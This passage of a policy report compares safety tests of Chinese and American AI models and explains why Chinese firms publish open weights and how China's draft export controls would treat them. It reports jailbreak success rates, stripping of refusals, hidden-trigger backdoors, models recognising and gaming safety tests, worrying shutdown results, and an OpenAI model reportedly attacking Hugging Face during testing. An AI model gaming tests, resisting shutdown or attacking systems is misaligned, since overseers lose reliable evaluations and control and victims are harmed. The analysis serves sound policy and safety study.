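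CAICT's figures are broadly consistent with CAISI's findings from two months earlier, although CAICT tested different abilities and didn't describe the weakness as a national one. CAICT's 2026 round may be less revealing, because companies that expect to do badly can stay away and those that take part have time to prepare. According to ChinAI, companies were invited to register for tests to be held in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results.

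### Political answers

Political censorship is the one difference that Chinese rules deliberately produce. CAISI's 2025 evaluation is evidence that the censorship affects answers given to foreign users. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes the dataset used for this comparison as a set of politically sensitive questions.

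According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the weights on local machines instead of using the developers' services, which can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since the other American models are closed. DeepSeek had no filter between its models and the testers, so the political slant must come from training and must be present in every downloaded copy that nobody has retrained. Filtering on the company's own website, a common explanation for political censorship in chatbots, cannot explain this result.

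The size of the effect is less certain. As with the hijacking figure, NIST gives the ratio without the rates, so a fourfold difference could mean 4% of answers against 1%, or 80% against 20%. An American government body also decided which statements counted as misleading. Many of these are factual claims that anyone can check, but others concern sovereignty disputes between governments.

The ratio also does not measure how often the models refused to answer. Refusals would be a poor measure of censorship under the Chinese system, because the filing test penalises models that refuse too many political questions. Counting refusals would also have recorded R1's evasive answer about Uyghur culture as a success.

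### Why the comparisons are difficult

#### Who runs the tests

CAISI's job includes promoting American AI. When it released the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the center, said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers therefore have reason to check which tests the center chose and which results it emphasised.

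The GLM-5.2 assessment is easier to trust than that announcement. CAISI explained its settings, reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to check that it was running the model properly, and reported results that favoured the Chinese model. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the public parts of the work. The safeguard questions are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they were fair.

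Concordia AI, by contrast, depends on good relations with Chinese companies and officials, and DeepSeek paid for one of its reports. Its finding that the GPT and Claude families had the most reliable safeguards is therefore stronger evidence than the same finding from Washington. Chinese academics also tested four American and two Chinese models for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma et al., 2026), which argues that evaluations are too fragmented because each tends to cover only one type of input or threat.

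These tests cannot settle every claim. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees, including the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. In theory, a developer in any country could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger, but failing to detect a difference is not evidence that one exists. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not cover such triggers.

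#### Age and strength

Some of the gap in 2025 may have come from comparing older models with newer ones. DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out in May 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* explains that CAISI tried to match models of similar ability when it compared costs. But for hijacking, CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with frontier American models.

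GLM-5.2 answered more of the biology questions in the safeguard tests than the American models, which included Opus 4.6 from February 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. Both of those models are older than GLM-5.2, so age cannot explain its results.

Safeguards do not improve automatically as models become more capable. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that models which reason before answering were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. A Chinese developer that catches up in capability will still have to work on safeguards separately.

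#### A bare model or a finished service

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and can also add separate filters that check requests and answers. Closed models reach the public with both protections, but someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added filters, because that is how people would get them if they ran the weights themselves. It tested the American models with the filters used in their public versions. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can obtain from each, but a poor way to judge how well each developer trained its model. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online services might give different results, especially for safeguards.

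Concordia AI found that guardrails improved V4 Pro's resistance to attack by up to 47.3 points, so a test of the bare weights could make DeepSeek's hosted service seem far more vulnerable than it is. That figure cannot be subtracted from CAISI's results because the scales differ too much.

#### Safeguards that people can remove

Tests of open-weight models with their refusals intact can also understate the danger, because users can strip out trained refusals. CAISI therefore treats its misuse results as a lower bound, since it measured only what people could get by writing prompts. GLM-5.2's refusals probably deter casual users, but they offer little protection against a skilled group that has the weights.

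American safeguards also fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a jailbreak works on a single attempt. In November 2026 the rate for help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a user who made 20 would have about a 69% chance of at least one success against Neon and 25% against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence clearly helps. The developer of a closed model can at least ban a user who keeps trying.

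#### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

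If American models detected tests more often than Chinese models in 2025, some of their apparent lead on behaviour may have come from behaving better in tests than in ordinary use. The gap in detection is smaller in newer comparisons, but the results are no better a guide to ordinary use, because both groups of models now detect many of the tests. The problem is worst for loss of control, where the tests depend on the model treating the situation as real.

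### Which differences remain

The best-supported difference is in safeguards against misuse. American, British and Chinese testers have all found that Chinese models help with dangerous tasks too readily, and both CAISI and Concordia AI found stronger protection in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The gap is smaller than it appeared from the 2025 figures of 94% and 8%, at least for openly malicious requests, most of which GLM-5.2 refused. It remains large for technical hacking tasks and for biology. Filters account for an unknown part of the gap, but someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the version without filters.

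The models' age and hosting also don't explain the political difference between Chinese and American models. CAISI found it in the weights themselves, and Chinese rules give developers a direct reason to put it there. It has little to do with whether a model would help with a cyberattack, so combining it with the misuse results in a single measure of safety would be misleading.

The evidence on hijacking no longer supports a general claim about Chinese models. DeepSeek's models were very vulnerable in 2025, but GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack and was weaker than closed American models only against tailored attacks. The tests show no clear national difference on loss of control. V4 Pro's shutdown results are worrying, but Grok had the steepest rise in Concordia AI's first report, and the stagnation Concordia described in May was a general trend.

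Even the misuse gap may be due more to open weights and differences between companies than to nationality. Concordia AI found in 2025 that open and closed models were about equally safe on average, except in biology, where open models were notably less safe. The two model families with the strongest safeguards were both American and closed, while the Chinese models that CAISI tested were all open. Testers could separate these explanations by testing Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model. If Ergo builds attacks and answers dangerous biology questions as readily as GLM-5.2 did, country of origin will explain much less of the gap than it now appears to.

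## Why Chinese firms publish weights and most American firms do not

A Chinese developer that has too few chips to serve its customers, and that foreign buyers don't trust, has much less to lose by publishing a model than OpenAI or Anthropic would. This explains more of the difference between the two countries than any instruction from Beijing, although the Chinese government has come to value open releases and could restrict them. The best recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K3. British and American testers found its safeguards weak.

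### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own service. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), more than any earlier open-weight model. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot uploaded the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download, on 27 July, as it had promised at the launch.

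The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets any company use the model internally for free. But a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. In late August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting K3, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026).

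K3's size makes such a licence worth more. Few customers can afford the hardware to run it themselves, so most will buy from a host, and a large host needs an agreement with Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) counted seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most did not undercut Moonshot, charging the same $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $15 per million that the model writes.

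### An illustration of what a firm gives up

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the choice works. Suppose customers want 100 units of a model's output, and each unit earns its supplier $1. If the developer publishes the weights, half the customers prefer another host, and other hosts can serve everyone the developer does not. In the last column, those hosts pay the developer 30% of their revenue, the most that Moonshot was seeking.

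| Developer's situation | Revenue if closed | Revenue if open, no fee | Revenue if open, 30% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can serve 20 units | $20 | $20 | $44 |
| Can serve 90 units | $90 | $50 | $65 |
| Can serve 90, but buyers of 60 units refuse to use its service | $40 | $20 | $44 |
| Can serve 90, and publishing raises demand to 140 units | $90 | $70 | $91 |

The firm that can serve only 20 units sells all of them whether or not it publishes its weights, because it is already turning customers away. The firm that can serve 90 units loses $40 by publishing, and the fee recovers only $15 of that.

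With more chips, the small firm would do better to keep its weights private. On these assumptions, publishing loses it money once it can serve more than 50 units if it collects no fee, or more than 65 if it does. The large firm would do better to publish if many buyers distrusted its service or if publishing attracted enough new demand, but only if it could collect the fee. The table leaves out computing costs. Including them would make publishing look somewhat better, since a developer pays nothing when another company runs the model on its own machines.

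### The shortage of computing power

Since 2022, American export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to advanced AI chips. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the chip shortage makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it. A developer that publishes a model can reach customers through data centres that other companies have paid for.

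*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of computing power since 2022 imply closer to 14%, still a very large disadvantage.

Moonshot's shortage began before K3. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) described tight limits on use in the spring and said some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in commitments to get priority. But the July pause on subscriptions cannot have caused the decision to publish K3, because Moonshot had already promised the weights. The pause also may not have been entirely due to chip controls. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new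 subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) attributed it mainly to Moonshot underestimating demand.

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, argue that the chip shortage is not the main reason Chinese companies publish weights. If it were, the companies with the fewest chips would be the most open. But Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, has published the most open models, while smaller start-ups often tried to sell access first. The paper also cites reports of unused capacity at Chinese cloud companies, and Meta's release of open models without export controls forcing it to do so.

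These are good objections to a single explanation for every company, but the shortage could still be one of Moonshot's reasons. Alibaba, unlike Moonshot, can earn money from an open model by renting out computers. Unused capacity elsewhere helps Moonshot only if the chips suit a model as demanding as K3 and Moonshot can afford to rent them.

The shortage also pushed Chinese developers towards cheaper designs. Many use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text. This reduces the cost a company has to recover, but Kotasthane and colleagues still cite an estimate of about $200 million to train a leading open-weight model in 2026. American officials say Moonshot saved money by training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to changes in the model's design.

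### Distrust, fame and staff

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but later switched to publishing weights. Li Zixuan, who runs several of its product lines, explained the change in a November 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *The Z.ai Playbook*, which Cheung and Wang quote. He said the success of DeepSeek's R1 showed Z.ai's leaders that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use the model. He also argued that a company has to enlarge the market before it can take a share of it.

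Li's other reason was trust. He said a Chinese company could not enter the American market without open weights because "people just don't accept your API". An American business unwilling to send its data to a company in Beijing can run the published model on its own machines or pay an American host for access to it. But James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in Scientific American that users still cannot see what data went into the model.

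Moonshot changed course in a similar way. Its first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected the response was so poor that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. In March 2024 its founder, Yang Zhilin, still said that open-sourcing a leading model "would very likely be irrational" and was something laggards might do. By August 2025, after the open release of Kimi K2, he described openness as a mixture of belief and strategy. For example, a start-up could build a specialised legal agent on K2 and become a customer Moonshot would not otherwise have found. Yang's 2024 remark suggests that Moonshot might stop publishing its best models if it ever took the lead.

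Publicity has helped these companies a great deal, though nobody can say how much of their growth it caused. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, its subscription income projected over a year, passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released K2.5. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this revenue had reached $300 million by June. The company was worth about $4 billion in late 2025, and a funding round had valued it at $50 billion by September 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

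The evidence that openness helps with hiring is mostly indirect. Liang said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect", and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers at Chinese laboratories see publication as a way to gain credibility abroad. Technical staff at Moonshot said in May 2026 that the research team favoured open models while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. A company that closes its models may therefore upset the researchers it most needs to keep.

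### Prices, cloud sales and chips

A free model that is nearly as good as an expensive one makes it harder to charge for the expensive one. K3's release put pressure on American technology shares because investors feared this effect. Kotasthane and colleagues regard the effect as one motive for open release, but acknowledge that businesses still pay premium prices for the best American models. The motive is also weak for any single Chinese company, because it bears the whole cost of its release while every competitor of OpenAI shares the benefit.

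Competition within China probably matters more. Companies had registered 820 language models with the Cyberspace Administration by early 2026, so a customer who disliked one developer's terms could easily find another. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the strongest defenders of closed models, yet Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

Cloud companies can profit from open models more directly. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says open models create demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the quarter to September 2025, but that includes much besides Qwen, so the free models' contribution is unclear. Tsai has also said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open source. Moonshot is trying to solve that problem with its licence.

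Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adjust their hardware and software to run a popular model without the developer's involvement. Liang believes Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage of Nvidia's software, although he says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. But a developer could give Huawei its weights privately, so the help to chipmakers better explains why the state likes open weights than why a start-up publishes them.

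### Chinese companies that keep models closed

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models and its best image and video generators closed, though it publishes some less important work. This would be hard to explain if national policy required openness. ByteDance can sell its models through its popular apps and cloud service, so it is closer to the firm in the illustration that can serve 90 units.

Alibaba has changed its approach more than once. It published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its technical team wanted to publish everything, while managers prioritized API income. Cheung and Wang note that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. Alibaba later also kept Qwen 3.7 closed, but on 19 July it promised to open Qwen 3.8.

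The Strategist suggests that Alibaba made this promise because Xi Jinping had called for openness at the World AI Conference two days earlier. Competition from Moonshot is an equally plausible reason. Moonshot had just launched K3, which outperformed most closed models, and had promised to give away the weights. That would have made a closed Qwen harder to sell. By late August, Alibaba was seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model.

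### American companies that publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the customers and the computing power to sell their best models themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues report that the largest Western companies have about a million or more processors for serving users. Publishing the weights would let other companies host the models and compete for those sales. Keeping the weights closed also lets a developer watch for misuse. Commercial interest and caution are therefore both reasons not to publish, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more.

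The American companies that publish weights mostly make their money in other ways, or keep a better model to sell. Meta, which earns most of its income from advertising, popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories built their early models on it. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more people run models of any kind. Amazon, the maker of Ergo, rents out computers, as Alibaba does.

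OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but they were weaker than the models it sells. Meinhardt and colleagues found that in December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the larger gpt-oss model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. Google also publishes the weights of one family of models and sells access to its best. Thinking Machines, a newer American company with less existing business to protect, published its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, the day before K3 appeared.

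### Who uses the Chinese models

Nobody can count all the copies of an open-weight model, because people run them on private machines, but figures from Hugging Face and OpenRouter show the trend among developers. Fortune (2026) provides the most recent figures.

| Date | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | Share of Hugging Face downloads | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
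| September 2025 | Share of newly adapted models on Hugging Face that used a Chinese base model | 63% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Share of use on OpenRouter that went to Chinese open-weight models | Rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Mid-July 2026 | Five most-used models on OpenRouter | All from Chinese companies | Fortune |

These figures show that Chinese models have become the usual starting point for people who adapt open models, but they exaggerate China's share of all AI use. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and it misses customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used.

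American companies gain mainly through lower costs and greater control. DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, said the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi and gets "better quality, cheaper cost". Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi to help build its coding model, Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's training data. Hardware makers benefit too. Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a Dell server with Nvidia chips as suitable for K3. If the cloud companies agreed to Moonshot's terms, they would keep at least 70% of the revenue.

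### Does Beijing direct the releases?

Cheung and Wang describe support for open weights as part of a national strategy. The state benefits because government offices, banks and the military can run a published model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. At least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. China can also offer free models to developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects those countries to adopt Chinese technical standards along with the models.

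But the companies seem to have made the choice first. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argued in 2025 that AI had been a minor issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success, and that companies chose openness to win users quickly. DeepSeek had little or no direct state support while it was building its breakthrough models, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government meeting only after the V3 model attracted attention. Official support for open source in general goes back at least to China's 2017 AI plan, so the companies were not acting against the state's wishes.

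Subsidies make it cheaper for companies to take risks, but most do not require them to publish weights. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model, which companies can also use to train closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly created favourable conditions rather than paying companies to release weights, although some local governments were starting to fund open-source work specifically.

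State shareholdings could give officials more influence. State bodies have invested in Z.ai, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, joined a funding round of more than $2 billion for Moonshot in May 2026. Moonshot had published K2 ten months earlier, so China Mobile's money cannot explain Moonshot's turn to open weights, though it may affect what Moonshot does next.

Officials have praised the results. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated K3 two days after its launch. Xi had called to "encourage open-source" the day before, as The Wire China (2026) reported. But the chair's statement from a meeting at the same conference also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters like intellectual property. In 2025 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in the party's main newspaper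 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs". Both statements, and the existence of Doubao as a closed model, are inconsistent with an order to publish everything.

The evidence fits the view that Chinese companies publish weights for business reasons, with approval and help from a state that could still change its policy. Moonshot has already had to dismantle its overseas holding company, after action by Chinese regulators, to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to Osawa in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A government that can make a company change its legal structure could also tell it to keep its next model closed, and the company might not object if by then it had enough chips to serve its own customers.

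## When a government or developer holds back weights

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Two months later, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for the country's largest and strongest models, although new open releases would get licences automatically. Neither step is known to have stopped a leading Chinese model from becoming public. The United States has no export rule on published weights, and the main US proposals would keep Chinese models out of sensitive American work.

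### The breach at Hugging Face

Caixin reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face tried to investigate the breach with American frontier models, but their guardrails blocked the work. It used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Investigating a break-in requires reading malicious code and working out what the attacker could do next, which a filter can easily misclassify as planning an attack. American testers had found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack when they framed it as a technical task. That permissiveness probably made it useful to Hugging Face.

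The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model with few restrictions. It is weaker evidence that the weights have to be public, because a developer can keep its weights private and still give vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But vetting takes time that a company in the middle of a breach may not have. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, whereas with a closed model it might have had to ask for help from the company whose model had attacked it.

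Attackers can also use open weights without permission. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software built around a model, which may itself be closed, so this does not prove that the attackers relied on open weights.

### How much danger publication adds

The main safety argument against publishing weights is that it can't be undone, whereas a developer that withholds a harmless model can still publish it later. Cheung and Wang add that once people have modified the weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can trace them. A developer therefore has good reason to wait if it is unsure how dangerous its model is.

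How much a developer gains by holding back weights depends on its competitors. Several Chinese companies publish models of similar strength, so if one of them held back, another might release a model with the same abilities a few months later. The delay would still give defenders some extra time, but it would not prevent the abilities from becoming public.

The danger also depends on who is using the model. Webster points out in Tech Policy Press that Anthropic had a skilled security team and a great deal of computing power, as well as Mythos, when it found old flaws in software such as the OpenBSD operating system. He asks whether any attackers have the skill, computers and motive to harm China and lack only a better open model, and answers "maybe and maybe not". Expertise seems to matter less for simpler attacks. When CAICT tested Chinese coding models in 2025, people without expertise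 got working attack code in almost a third of attempts.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which does have enough, already has stronger models. This may reassure Chinese officials, but a criminal could still rent time on a hosted copy of the model to rob a small company, although the host might notice and ban the account.

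Supporters of open weights argue that publication also makes models easier to check. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, made this case to a Chinese audience in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). It argued that training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so many institutes and governments can look for faults once they have the weights. Small teams can also build safety tools around an open model. This is true, but outsiders don't always need the weights to test a model. The American and British institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot uploaded it. Finding a fault in a published model also doesn't repair the copies people already have.

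Open weights protect users against losing a service they depend on. A closed Chinese model would keep a Chinese bank's data in the country and let officials supervise the developer, but the developer could still cut off the bank's access. Gu Lingyun of Peking University therefore described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, even though he worries about losing track of the copies. Anthropic's customers were similarly dependent in June, when the American government forced Fable 5 offline.

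A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. For biological and chemical risks, Webster mentions training the model to refuse and leaving key information out of its training data. The second method should work better after publication, because anyone with the weights can train away a refusal, but someone who wants to restore missing knowledge first has to find it. Leaving out information works less well for hacking, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

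### How Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026. The company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software. That was higher than the American models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost twice the 43.2% Z.ai had reported for GLM-5. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop working attacks from real flaws, only those two American models scored higher than GLM-5.3.

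Because of these results, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. On the same day, it opened a website for flaws that GLM models had found. There were more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical, and some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Open-source maintainers could also have a GLM model scan their code.

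The exact release date of GLM-5.3's weights is unclear. Epoch AI treated the model as open-weight in its 16 October comparison, and on 22 October EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described it as downloadable.

It is also hard to tell what the extra testing changed. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, concluded that the released model lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse. CAISI assessed the model's hacking ability, which does not show whether the safeguards had improved since 14 August. Z.ai would have to publish results from the same misuse tests, run before and after the delay, to settle that.

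Two weeks is not much longer than Moonshot usually waits to release weights. It uploaded Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch and K3.1 Pro's after 12 days. GLM-5.3 differed mainly in the reason Z.ai gave for the delay and in the early access for defenders. That access may have been the most useful part of the delay, since the partners could find and fix some flaws before attackers had the same tool. But many organisations take longer than two weeks to install an available patch.

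OpenAI had followed a similar timetable with GPT-5.6 a few weeks earlier, giving about 20 companies 13 days of access before the public launch. After the launch, OpenAI could still monitor how people used the model and block users. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once it released the weights.

Concordia AI noted in October that Moonshot has reportedly limited offensive hacking too. If the limits are in Moonshot's own service, they do not apply to downloaded copies. If Moonshot trained them into a newer model, they would come with its weights, but a skilled user could remove them.

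### Chinese proposals for tiers

Chinese legal scholars have argued for several years that the state should treat open models according to their risk. Under this approach, known as tiered governance, developers could publish ordinary models freely, stronger models would go through a review, and the most sensitive would stay in the country.

Chen Bing of Nankai University set out a detailed proposal in May 2026, at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish it only within strict limits.

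Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, and any model whose published parameters could help someone find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would have barred Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and it would probably have barred other developers from publishing most strong coding models.

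In July China's Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that the limits might take the form of licences and might cover both open and closed models. Officials also raised the possibility of making it a national security offence to steal or leak Chinese model technology, and of restricting funding for AI start-ups. These last two proposals have little to do with whether a published model helps criminals, so the talks were about protecting Chinese technology as well as preventing misuse.

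Webster expected Chinese officials to restrict open releases only if the security risks outweighed the economic and reputational benefits and could not be reduced in other ways. He doubted that fear of dissidents would prompt restrictions, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. A cyberattack or a laboratory demonstration involving a dangerous pathogen seemed more likely to change officials' minds. Officials may also expect American companies, whose models are some months ahead, to encounter new dangers first. That would give China time to stop a release if the Americans noticed the danger and disclosed it.

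### What Announcement No. 48 requires now

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48. It contains a draft revision of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录) and a separate duty to register certain exports. The duty took effect the same day, but the draft still needs a final decision.

A company must register on the Commerce Ministry's website before it exports any technology listed in the draft. Each company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. According to the ministry's spokesperson, this requirement covers transfers of ownership to someone abroad, licences for foreign use of Chinese technology, and cases in which a foreigner takes over the technology's owner. The ministry can add other cases. Exports begun but not finished by 16 October also count.

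The ministry said it wanted to learn what companies want to export and to guard against possible risks. Its spokesperson described a duty to register but did not mention a safety test or a wait for approval. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### What the draft would restrict

The catalogue has two parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies may never export technologies in the first part, while those in the second are restricted. Companies can apply for a licence to export the restricted technologies. The draft would add 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones. Of these 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine.

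The draft would ban exports of AI systems that generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of those that help find software flaws. It would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", two Chinese legal categories for data that affects national security or other major interests. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the restriction on important data would apply to models of any size.

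The draft would also restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first figure also appears in California's and New York's AI laws. Developers often estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and the number of tokens in the training data. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, which keeps this figure low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but uses 100 billion for each token, and that its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

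6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

That is less than a fifth of the threshold for computing operations, but the model would still be restricted because it exceeds the parameter threshold. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would also be restricted, however much computing power Moonshot used to train it. The parameter test is easier to check, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters but only the developer knows how much computing power the training took.

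The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, applied the conditions to four Chinese models.

| Model | Condition it meets | Are the weights public? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes, for the open version | Published version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten rank, although it has only 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | Published version exempt |
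| Ernie 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | Transfers abroad restricted |

The conditions measure a model's size and rank better than its danger. A model can fall out of the top ten because others improve, while remaining just as useful to an attacker. It is also unclear who would rank the models. The entries on malicious code and software flaws are closer to a safety test, but it is unclear how they would apply to a general model such as GLM-5.3, which can find flaws as well as write ordinary programs. If officials counted such a model as malicious-code technology, they could ban its export outright.

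### Whether a first release needs a licence

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or an academic paper. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so that version falls outside the controls even though it meets their parameter test.

The exemption for public technology cannot yet apply to the next large model, because the technology is not public until the developer uploads the weights. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models published in the past are exempt and that future open releases can get automatic licences. The Commerce Ministry says such exports could essentially go ahead as soon as a company reports them.

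The ministry has not explained whether officials could delay or refuse an "automatic" licence if a model seemed dangerous. It is also unclear what happens if a developer first publishes the weights on a Chinese site. Taken literally, the exemption would cover the model from then on, and foreigners could download it. Officials could close that gap by treating the first upload as an export wherever the site is. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the companies consulted on the draft now care more about whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

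Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that other ways of using a model abroad get different treatment.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence needed |
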